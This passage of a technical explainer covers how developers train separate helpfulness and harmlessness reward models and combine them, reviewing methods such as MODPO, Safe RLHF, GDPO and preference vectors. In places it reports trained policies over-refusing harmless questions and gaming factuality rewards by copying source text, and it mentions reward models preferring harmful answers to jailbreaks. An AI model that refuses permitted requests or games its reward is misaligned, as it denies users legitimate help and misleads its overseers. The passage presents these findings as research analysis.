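The comparison has two weaknesses. The people and GPT-4.1 labelled different sets of feedback, with different mixes of authors. GPT-4.1 also gave very high content scores, averaging between 91 and 99 out of 100 for each of the ten models that wrote the feedback. If almost every response gets top marks on two dimensions, there is little variation to correlate.

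Separate ratings may also be wrong. GPT-4.1's agreement with people on the content dimensions had a kappa of only 0.315. Language models also don't always keep dimensions apart. For example, when GPT-4 labelled a travel plan for UltraFeedback, it counted the same mistake against both truthfulness and honesty.

### Looking for the dimensions inside reward models

A reward model trained on overall preferences gives only one score, but the network may still represent several qualities internally. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, MRMBench, to test this. It covers harmlessness, using labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the five HelpSteer dimensions. The method, called probing, has three steps.

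1. Give the reward model a prompt and a response, and save the internal representation from which it would calculate the score.
2. Keep the reward model fixed and train a simple classifier to predict the human label on one dimension from that representation.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 new examples, then repeat the process for the other dimensions.

The easy version has two labels for each dimension, such as "harmful" and "harmless". The hard version adds a middle label, such as "minorly harmful". These are some results from the easy version:

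| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 82.2% |

No model ranked near the top on every dimension. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data covered some dimensions better than others, or that current training methods don't balance them well. On the hard version, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's average fell from 79.6% to 67.0%. Its accuracy was only 51.5% on correctness but stayed high on harmlessness, at 87.3%.

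Some of the scores in the table may have another explanation. Five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if about 91% of the test examples had the same label and the classifiers always predicted it. The similar scores for verbosity and coherence may have the same cause. If so, harmlessness is the only dimension in the table on which the models clearly differ, and high scores on the others don't show that a model recognises those qualities.

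Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. Reward models that scored higher on a dimension of the hard version produced policies that did better on that dimension, with correlations above 0.8. But the ten models differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. More data may improve every dimension at once, so the result doesn't show that the scores measure the dimensions separately.

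Probing can show that a representation contains information about harm, but not whether the reward model uses it to calculate a score. The researchers tried to address this by measuring how close a new response's representation was to typical examples from each dimension. If the response was far from all of them, they treated its reward as unreliable and left it out of the policy's training. The policy then won 62.5% of comparisons with the original SFT model, compared with 57.3% after ordinary training and 54.3% when they removed the same number of responses at random.

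Direct tests of the scores also show that a model that judges one dimension well may judge another less well. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models and language models on separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. When picking the best of several responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for helpfulness and twelfth for harmlessness, while Starling-RM-34B ranked eleventh and second. The benchmark's labels came from GPT-4, which agreed with people on 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs.

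### Helpful, harmless and mixed reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined what happens when one reward model learns both dimensions. They trained six small language models as reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness half, and on both halves together. They repeated each training run three times, giving 54 reward models. The models trained on both halves had a single output for both kinds of label.

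The researchers then tested the models on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks from three benchmarks. They measured how many of the specialists' correct judgements the mixed model also got right:

retention = (correct judgements shared by the mixed model and at least one specialist) / (correct judgements by at least one specialist)

Retention averaged 57% on the helpfulness tasks and 62% on the harmlessness tasks. It was high on simple tasks, such as choosing between a strong and a weak answer to an ordinary request (93%) and refusing offensive requests (87%). It fell to about 24% on some tasks in which the worse response looks helpful but doesn't follow the instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on both objectives causes interference.

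These percentages make the loss look larger than it is. If all three models guessed at random between two responses, retention would be 50%, because the mixed model would miss half of what the specialists got right. Retention also includes the harmless specialist's correct judgements on helpfulness tasks. On the deceptive tasks, that specialist was often right, while the helpful specialist usually chose the wrong response. The mixed model behaved much like the helpful specialist, and its average accuracy over all the helpfulness tasks was about 50%, compared with the helpful specialist's 51%.

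On the harmlessness tasks, the mixed models averaged 61% and the harmless specialists 71%. But most of these tasks reward refusal. XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive refusal, includes both dangerous requests and safe ones that resemble them:

| Training data | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
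| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The specialists mostly gave higher scores to one kind of response, whatever the prompt. The mixed model did worse than the better specialist in each column, but it was the only one that distinguished reasonably well between the two kinds of request. In the running example, a harmlessness specialist would probably give the higher score to the refusal to help spy on a partner, but it might also score a refusal higher when a user asks how to read their own old messages.

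#### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons that were most active on each kind of data. About half of these neurons were the same in the helpful and harmless specialists. Random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by about 30%, so chance explains much of the overlap but not all of it.

The researchers tested what the neurons do by setting their activations to zero. Doing this to the harmlessness neurons in the harmless specialist reduced its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 percentage points. Doing it to the helpfulness neurons in the helpful specialist reduced its accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

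Removing the shared neurons from the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons found in only one specialist changed accuracy by about a point at most. There were more shared neurons than neurons found in either specialist alone, but not enough to explain the difference.

The researchers then copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. If the neurons represented something useful for both objectives, copying from either specialist should have changed accuracy in the same direction. They scored each task +1 if the two changes were in the same direction and −1 if they were in opposite directions. The average score was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with about +0.4 for randomly chosen neurons, and close to zero on helpfulness tasks. The evidence for conflict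 inside the network is therefore mostly about harmlessness and comes from only eight tasks.

#### Small models

The largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters, and the smallest has about a tenth as many. The table compares each mixed model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF data with the average accuracy of the two specialists, each tested on its own kind of data.

| Starting model | Specialists' average | Mixed model | Approximate gap in points |
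|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 4 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 6 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1 |

The gap almost disappears in the largest SmolLM2 model, although the GPT-2 models show no steady trend. Interference may be mainly a problem for networks too small to learn both tasks well. Many reward models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show whether they have the same problem.

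All 54 models were also trained on HH-RLHF, which uses different prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The results could differ with a dataset that labels the same pairs for both, or with a shared network that has a separate output for each dimension and so would not have to fit conflicting labels with a single score.

### Hummer: choosing dimensions that conflict less

In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the conflict in the data itself. They first defined a measure of it, which they call alignment dimension conflict (ADC).

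1. Train one reward model on the whole dataset and measure its accuracy on each dimension.
2. Make a copy for each dimension and train each copy further on that dimension alone.
3. Record any fall in accuracy on the other dimensions. Ignore improvements.
4. Square the falls and average them.

Suppose extra training on helpfulness lowers harmlessness accuracy by 10 percentage points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers helpfulness accuracy by 6. The ADC is then (10² + 6²) / 2 = 68. It would be zero if neither kind of extra training lowered accuracy on the other dimension.

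To build the Hummer dataset, the researchers gave 400 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback to GPT-4 and asked which response in each pair was better, and on what dimension. This produced 37 dimensions, which GPT-4 then reduced to six that were meant to conflict as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Finally, GPT-4 scored the rest of the pairs on all six, and the researchers assigned each pair to the dimension on which the two responses' scores differed most.

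They also adjusted the mixture of data during training, so that dimensions with below-average accuracy got more examples.

| Dataset | Dimensions | ADC | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.0 | 56.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.2 | 68.3% |
| Hummer, ordinary sampling | 6 | 14.4 | 68.6% |
| Hummer, adjusted sampling | 6 | 11.0 | 71.5% |

With ordinary sampling, Hummer's ADC is about a fifth to a sixth of the other two datasets' ADCs. ADC squares the falls, which makes the difference look larger. An ADC of 85.0 corresponds to a typical fall of about 9 percentage points, and an ADC of 14.4 to a fall of about 4. Less conflict alone also did little for accuracy. With ordinary sampling, Hummer scored only 0.2 points higher than UltraFeedback on RewardBench. Most of the improvement came from adjusting the mixture, although Hummer also had fewer pairs.

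Wu and colleagues also tested whether extra training on one dimension made the reward models more likely to prefer harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Before this training, every model preferred the harmful response about 46% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing. Extra helpfulness training raised this rate by 6.2 points for the HH-RLHF model, while the largest increase for Hummer with ordinary sampling was 3.8 points. Extra empathy training lowered Hummer's rate by 11.7 points, so empathy seems to overlap with harmlessness.

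Hummer has no harmlessness dimension, which removes the best-known source of conflict. Its method of sorting pairs also discards some evidence of conflict. If one response is more accurate and the other more concise, the pair goes into only one dataset, and the label on the other dimension is lost. The same would happen to the two responses about a partner's messages if GPT-4 scored them for helpfulness and harmlessness. Sorting would lower the measured conflict, but users would still make requests for which the more helpful response is the more harmful one.

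## Combining the separate rewards to train a model

When the more helpful response is also the more harmful one, a policy can't maximize both rewards, so the developer has to combine the two reward models' scores into one training signal.

### The weighted sum

The simplest method is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

The weights usually add up to 1 and together form the weight vector. The policy trains on R as if it came from a single reward model, with the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

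The table gives invented scores for the four responses to the question about a partner's messages. A explains how to read the messages, B declines and suggests a conversation, C refuses without explanation, and D vaguely suggests looking at the phone at night. The last three columns show the weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores for different helpfulness weights, with the remaining weight on harmlessness.

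| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| C | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| D | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

B scores highest until the weight on helpfulness passes two-thirds, and then A does. C never wins because B beats it on both dimensions.

A developer can train a separate policy for each of several weight vectors and plot each policy's average scores on the two dimensions, which takes one training run per point. The policies that no other policy beats on one dimension without scoring lower on the other approximate the Pareto front.

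A limitation of the method is that no weight gives D the highest combined reward, even though neither A nor B beats it on both dimensions. A policy that gave A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time would average 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, which is better than D, but four users in ten would get instructions for spying. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested weighted sums on small artificial problems with a known Pareto front. Policies trained on preferences from a weighted sum missed large parts of the front. Maximising one reward while keeping the other above a minimum came much closer.

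### When the scores have different scales

Equal weights give two dimensions equal influence only if their scores vary by similar amounts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, measured how far apart two general-purpose reward models typically score the better and worse responses in a pair. The difference was 4 to 10 points for Skywork, depending on the dimension tested, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If a helpfulness model used Skywork's scale and a harmlessness model used ArmoRM's, a policy trained with equal weights would learn almost nothing from the harmlessness scores.

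Rewards for two dimensions can differ in scale even if both are trained with the Bradley-Terry model. If 95% of annotators agree on a typical harmlessness pair and 70% agree on a typical helpfulness pair, the score differences are 2.9 and 0.8. With equal weights, harmlessness would then count more than three times as much as helpfulness, simply because people disagree less about it.

The usual remedy is to standardise each reward by subtracting its average over a sample of responses and dividing by its standard deviation. The result depends on the sample. Harmlessness scores vary widely across responses to red-teaming prompts but hardly at all across responses to recipe requests, so a developer who used recipe requests would divide by a tiny number and greatly inflate the harmlessness reward.

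### Normalising each reward during training

Many recent systems standardise rewards during reinforcement learning, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates several responses to the same prompt. To calculate each response's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

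Developers who train a model with several rewards have usually added the rewards together and then normalised the total. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a model that turns music into computer programs, points out that the reward with the most variation can then dominate, whatever the weights. According to *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), conflicting rewards cause another problem. When one reward rises as the other falls, the total barely changes, so normalising divides by a very small standard deviation and turns noise into large advantages. For example, two responses with totals of 1.00 and 1.02 get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2.

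*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group, then weighting and adding the results. The method then normalises the advantages over the whole batch to keep them from growing as developers add more rewards. The table compares the two methods before that final step, for a pair of responses and two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards.

| What the two responses satisfy | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
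|---|---|---|
| Neither reward; one reward | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Neither reward; both rewards | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| The first reward only; the second reward only | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO gives a stronger signal when one response is better on both rewards. It changes nothing in the last row, which is the case that matters most for helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, suppose two responses satisfy only the first reward and a third satisfies only the second. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so the advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues use this example and state that they are non-zero. The policy gets no signal from such a conflict until someone gives one reward more weight.

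In tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GDPO instead of GRPO raised its accuracy at calling software tools from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. All these rewards came from automatic checks, so the experiments don't show how well GDPO works with noisier reward models trained on human labels.

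Normalisation also doesn't guarantee that changing the weights will change a policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. When they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, and it clearly rose only at 0.25.

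They solved this by giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could similarly reward helpfulness only when a response is safe. Refusing is often easier than giving a useful answer, so harmlessness may be the easy reward in some training runs.

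### Deriving MODPO

Training a policy by reinforcement learning for every weight vector takes a lot of compute. Zhou and colleagues developed MODPO, which avoids reinforcement learning by training the policy directly on the comparisons for one dimension and bringing in the other dimensions through their reward models. The derivation for helpfulness comparisons and a harmlessness reward model has four steps.

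1. For any reward R, a known formula gives the policy that best balances reward against the penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

   π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1. It is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible response.

2. Solving for R expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

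   R(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

3. The reward is a weighted sum, R = w · r_helpful + (1 − w) · r_harmless. Solving for helpfulness gives

   r_helpful = ( R − (1 − w) · r_harmless ) / w

4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that annotators pick a response depends on the difference between the two helpfulness scores. Substituting steps 2 and 3 into that difference removes Z(x), because both responses have the same prompt. This leaves a loss that a developer can calculate:

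   loss = −log σ( (β/w) · Δ − ((1 − w)/w) · m )

Here Δ measures how far the policy has moved towards the chosen response, compared with the SFT model:

Δ = log( π(chosen) / π_SFT(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_SFT(rejected) )

The other quantity, m, is the difference in harmlessness:

m = r_harmless(chosen) − r_harmless(rejected)

The whole term containing m is called the margin. With more than two dimensions, the margin is the weighted sum of the reward differences on all the other dimensions, divided by the weight on the dimension with comparisons.

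When w is 1, the margin disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary DPO loss. When w is 0.5, it becomes

loss = −log σ( 2βΔ − m )

so the margin is exactly the difference in harmlessness scores.

#### How the margin changes the training

In the table of invented scores, A is 2 points more helpful than B, so about 88% of annotators would pick A. A is also 4 points less harmless, so m is −4 when A is the chosen response. Before training, the policy is identical to the SFT model and Δ is 0. With equal weights, the formula gives a probability of σ(4), or 98%, that an annotator picks A.

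That prediction is too high. Lowering it to 88% requires 2βΔ + 4 = 2, so βΔ must be −1. If β is 0.5, Δ is −2, and A becomes about 7.4 times less likely relative to B than it was under the SFT model. Training moves the policy towards B even though most annotators picked A, because the margin alone implies a stronger preference for A than their labels show.

In general, the loss is lowest when

βΔ = w · (difference in helpfulness) + (1 − w) · m

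As w approaches zero, the policy follows the harmlessness model and the helpfulness comparisons have almost no influence. Training also becomes delicate, because the loss divides everything inside σ by w. At a weight of 0.01, the formula multiplies m by 99. If βΔ is just 0.1 below 0.99m, the number inside σ is −10 and the loss for that pair is about 10. The formula is undefined at w = 0. For their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained the harmlessness reward model as a language model, so it could also serve as the policy with no weight on helpfulness. In the experiments on long answers, the smallest weight was 0.1.

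MODPO still needs rewards on comparable scales. If the harmlessness model's scores were ten times as large, m would be too, and the policy would be much more cautious than the developer would expect from the weight.

#### Results on BeaverTails and long answers

Zhou and colleagues first tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, starting from Alpaca-7B. They replaced the human labels with labels from two public reward models and used the same models to score the results, so they knew what the policies were supposed to learn. They trained policies at six weights from 0 to 1 and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards.

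MODPO's front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning. Its policies were generally more helpful, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy can easily learn to refuse, which earns a high harmlessness score. MODPO also beat two simpler extensions of DPO. One trained a separate policy on each dataset and averaged the policies' parameters, and the other trained on both datasets at once with a weighted loss.

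For the policies trained on human labels, the researchers measured how often each one beat the SFT model, using GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness. They used GPT-3.5 for helpfulness because GPT-4's content policy did not allow it to judge how helpful answers to red-teaming prompts were. MODPO again had the better Pareto front.

On the long-answer data from Fine-Grained RLHF, MODPO did better than reinforcement learning whether the dimension added to ordinary preferences was relevance, factuality or completeness. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had more trouble with relevance and factuality because those rewards are either +1 or −1 for each part of the answer, which makes training noisier. With more weight on factuality or completeness, some policies began copying passages from the source text. Copying avoids false statements and omissions, so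 it earns high rewards without producing a good answer.

Training one policy with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours for safety and 9.4 for long answers, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for reinforcement learning. The reduction in training time is the firmest result, because no people judged the finished policies, and those for long answers were scored with the reward models used in training.

### Limiting harm in Safe RLHF

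A fixed weight sets how much harm a gain in helpfulness can justify, but not how much harm the finished policy will do. For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm instead. Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less, the range that their cost model associates with safe responses. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

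maximise the average reward, subject to: average cost ≤ limit

The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, so the average response in those two rounds had to be well inside the safe range.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a weighted sum whose weight changes during training. The policy maximises

average reward − λ · (average cost − limit)

where λ is called the multiplier. After each update of the policy, the researchers also update λ:

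log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

In the second and third rounds, the step size α was 0.04. If λ is 1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises log λ by 0.08, so λ becomes 1.08, while an average cost 2 points below the limit lowers λ to 0.92. Using the logarithm keeps λ positive. The researchers also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so harm gets half the total weight when λ is 1 and three-quarters when λ is 3.

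Harm therefore gets more weight while the policy exceeds the harm limit. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness has more influence on training, which reduces the incentive to refuse everything.

#### Comparison with seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training on reward − ν · cost, with a fixed weight ν. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF did better than either.

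The result is a little surprising, because Safe RLHF also trains on a weighted sum once λ settles. In simple problems, the best policy under a limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight. The advantage could come from changing the weight as the policy changes, or from λ settling at a value that the researchers did not try, such as 1.5. Testing seven weights, four of them at 2 or below, isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Adjusting λ during training is useful either way, since it finds a suitable weight in one run instead of seven.

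#### Results after three rounds

Over the three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The researchers also converted pairwise judgements into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Based on human judgements, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. These differences correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80% against Alpaca-7B. Based on GPT-4's judgements, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

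These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new labels, reward models and cost models in each round. The researchers did not run three rounds with a fixed weight, so the drop to 2.45% doesn't show how much the adjustable multiplier contributed. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so some test attacks resembled ones used in training.

### Rare but severe harm

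A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses offset very harmful ones. Suppose 90 of a policy's 100 responses have a cost of −2, and the other ten have a cost of 10. The average is −0.8, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is extremely harmful.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, make this objection and propose limiting the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new policy's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for the SFT model, and compares the two lists position by position. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any position, it is at least as safe across the whole distribution, including among the worst responses. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

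RAD doesn't strictly require this during training. It adds up the improvements at all the positions where the new policy has a lower cost, and requires the total to reach a set amount. Positions where the new policy has a higher cost don't reduce the total, so a policy could pass by making safe responses safer while its worst responses got worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if these higher-cost positions disappear, and report that they typically do as training proceeds. A developer can also give more weight to the high-cost end of the list. One version, based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the worst responses.

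The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on BeaverTails with several versions of RAD, and with Safe RLHF for comparison. The cost model judged which responses were safe. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini compared each version's responses with those from Safe RLHF.

| Policy | Safe responses on BeaverTails | HarmBench result against Safe RLHF (win / tie / loss) |
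|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, all positions equal | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, one position only | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, worst responses only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, weight rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but two of the versions in the table produced fewer. Using the whole distribution wasn't enough to improve safety. The better results came from putting extra weight on the worst responses.

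The CVaR version gives the clearest support for the objection. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst responses had lower costs, so a developer who looked only at the average would have picked Safe RLHF despite its worse extremes. The reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's responses as more helpful than the CVaR version's, while the exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Both versions can limit a severe harm only if the cost model detects it, and the cost model has the fewest training examples for rare harms.

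### Limits without reward models

Agnihotri and colleagues' multi-objective preference optimization method also uses limits, but works directly on comparisons. It trains the policy to maximise the probability that people prefer its responses on a main dimension, while keeping that probability above a minimum on each of the others. Because estimates from a limited dataset can be too optimistic, the method applies the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of that probability.

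Developers rarely know what minimum score to set for a secondary dimension, so the method regularly resets it to a fixed fraction of the score a recent version of the policy achieved. This avoids a search over possible values. It also means that if the policy gets worse on that dimension, the next minimum will be lower.

In tests scored by public reward models, the method did better than MODPO on both helpfulness (0.29 compared with 0.21) and harmlessness (0.26 compared with 0.20) for phi-1.5, a small language model. When the researchers used a larger model and added humour as a third dimension, the method scored highest among the multi-objective methods on helpfulness and humour, but another method, PARM, did better on harmlessness (0.23 compared with 0.17).

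### Changing the balance with the prompt

A single weight vector treats a request for a soup recipe and a request for help with spying in the same way. Meta avoided this in *Llama 2* by switching between its two reward models:

- Use the safety score if Meta has tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe responses, or if the response's safety score is below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

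If Meta had tagged the question about a partner's messages, only the safety score would count, and B would beat A however useful A's instructions were. For a soup recipe, only the helpfulness score would normally count. The threshold of 0.15 catches dangerous answers to untagged prompts by replacing a helpfulness score that may be high with a very low safety score.

The rule needs no weights, but it is abrupt. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.16 gets full credit for helpfulness, while one with a score of 0.14 gets none. On a tagged prompt, a more helpful response earns a higher reward only if its safety score is also higher. Dai and colleagues criticise Meta's approach as slow to adapt to new uses because developers have to adjust the balance by hand.

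*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which adds a smaller gating network to a reward model with 19 dimensions. The gating network reads the prompt and gives each dimension a weight. These weights vary continuously with the prompt, so harmlessness can count for more on a dangerous request and correctness for more on a factual question. Because the gating network does not read the response, all responses to a prompt get the same weights.

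The developers hold the 19 scores fixed and train the gating network on overall preferences to learn the weights that best predict which response people preferred. ArmoRM scored 92.2% on RewardBench's safety questions and 76.8% on its hardest chat questions. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) used ArmoRM to choose between rewritten versions of private text, partly because the weights adapt to the context.

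Learned weights bring back some of the ambiguity that separate labels were supposed to remove. If annotators usually preferred the longer response, the gating network can learn to put more weight on dimensions that favour length. A developer can still inspect the weights for a prompt to see which dimensions most affected the result, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model.

### Preference vectors

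All the methods so far fix the balance before or during the policy's training. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) set it after training. They use separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF.

1. Train one copy of the SFT model with DPO to prefer the more helpful responses.
2. Swap the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, and train another copy to prefer the less helpful ones.
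3. Subtract the second copy's parameters from the first's. The result is the helpfulness vector.
4. Do the same with the harmlessness labels.
5. Add both vectors to the SFT model, each multiplied by a coefficient η:

θ = θ_SFT + η_helpful · v_helpful + η_harmless · v_harmless

Changing a coefficient takes seconds and needs no further training. LexReward merged reward models in a similar way, but here the sum is the finished policy.

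Liang and colleagues found that the unhelpful and harmful copies were only partly the reverse of the helpful and harmless ones. The changes from opposite labels had cosine similarities between −0.47 and −0.71, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Using both kinds of copies also gave better results than using the helpful and harmless copies alone.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with both coefficients set to 1. Reward Soup trains one policy for each reward model and averages their parameters. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and the refusal rate was measured on harmless factual questions.

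| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors were slightly more helpful and less harmless than Safe RLHF, and refused about half as often. People ranked four methods' responses to up to 100 questions. Preference vectors won 77.5% of the resulting comparisons for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF won 31.8%. For harmlessness, preference vectors won 52.2% and Safe RLHF won 55.0%.

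Much of the difference in refusals may come from DPO. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors from policies trained with reinforcement learning, the reward models gave the same model higher scores on both dimensions, but it refused 69.8% of the harmless questions. A policy can evidently score well on both dimensions and still be of little use.

New dimensions are easy to add, although the vectors interfere with one another. When the researchers added vectors for honesty and psychologically supportive answers to a smaller model, its helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. The resulting model was still better than the SFT model on all four dimensions. There is also no principled way to choose the coefficients. The researchers tried several values on a validation set and chose 1.

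### Who chooses the weights

In most of these methods the developer chooses, though not always by setting a weight.

| Method | What sets the balance | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or MODPO | A weight vector for each policy | The developer |
| Safe RLHF | A limit on average cost | The developer; the multiplier then adjusts itself |
| Llama 2's rule | Tagged prompts and a safety threshold | The developer |
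| ArmoRM | Weights learned from overall preferences | The annotators, indirectly |
| Preference vectors | Coefficients set after training | The developer or the user |

A limit is often easier to justify than a weight, because a developer can check it against examples. With a suitable cost model, a score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, while a weight of 0.6 has meaning only for a particular pair of reward models. Agnihotri and colleagues ask, "what does '0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe' imply?" and add that users rarely state their preferences as numbers.

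Zhou and colleagues suggest training a range of policies so that groups with different values can each pick one. This works well for qualities such as length or tone, where the choice mainly affects the person making it. Harmlessness is different because the harm can fall on someone else. With preference vectors, a user who controlled the coefficients could make the one for harmlessness negative and get a model that favours harmful responses. The user who wants to read a partner's messages would have a reason to do this, and the partner would have no say.

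## Separate labels compared with one overall judgement

The main argument against overall judgements is that annotators weigh the dimensions differently. A reward model trained on their pooled judgements learns a weighting that nobody chose.

### Weights that nobody chose

Suppose all annotators rank the four responses about a partner's messages A, D, B, C for helpfulness and B, C, D, A for harmlessness. When they give an overall preference, 55% consider only helpfulness and 45% consider only harmlessness. The dataset doesn't record which group each annotator belongs to.

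In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on labels affected by hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against the others.

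| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains how to read the messages | | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B: declines and suggests talking | 45% | | 100% | 45% | 63% |
| C: refuses without explanation | 45% | 0% | | 45% | 30% |
| D: vaguely suggests looking at the phone | 45% | 55% | 55% | | 52% |

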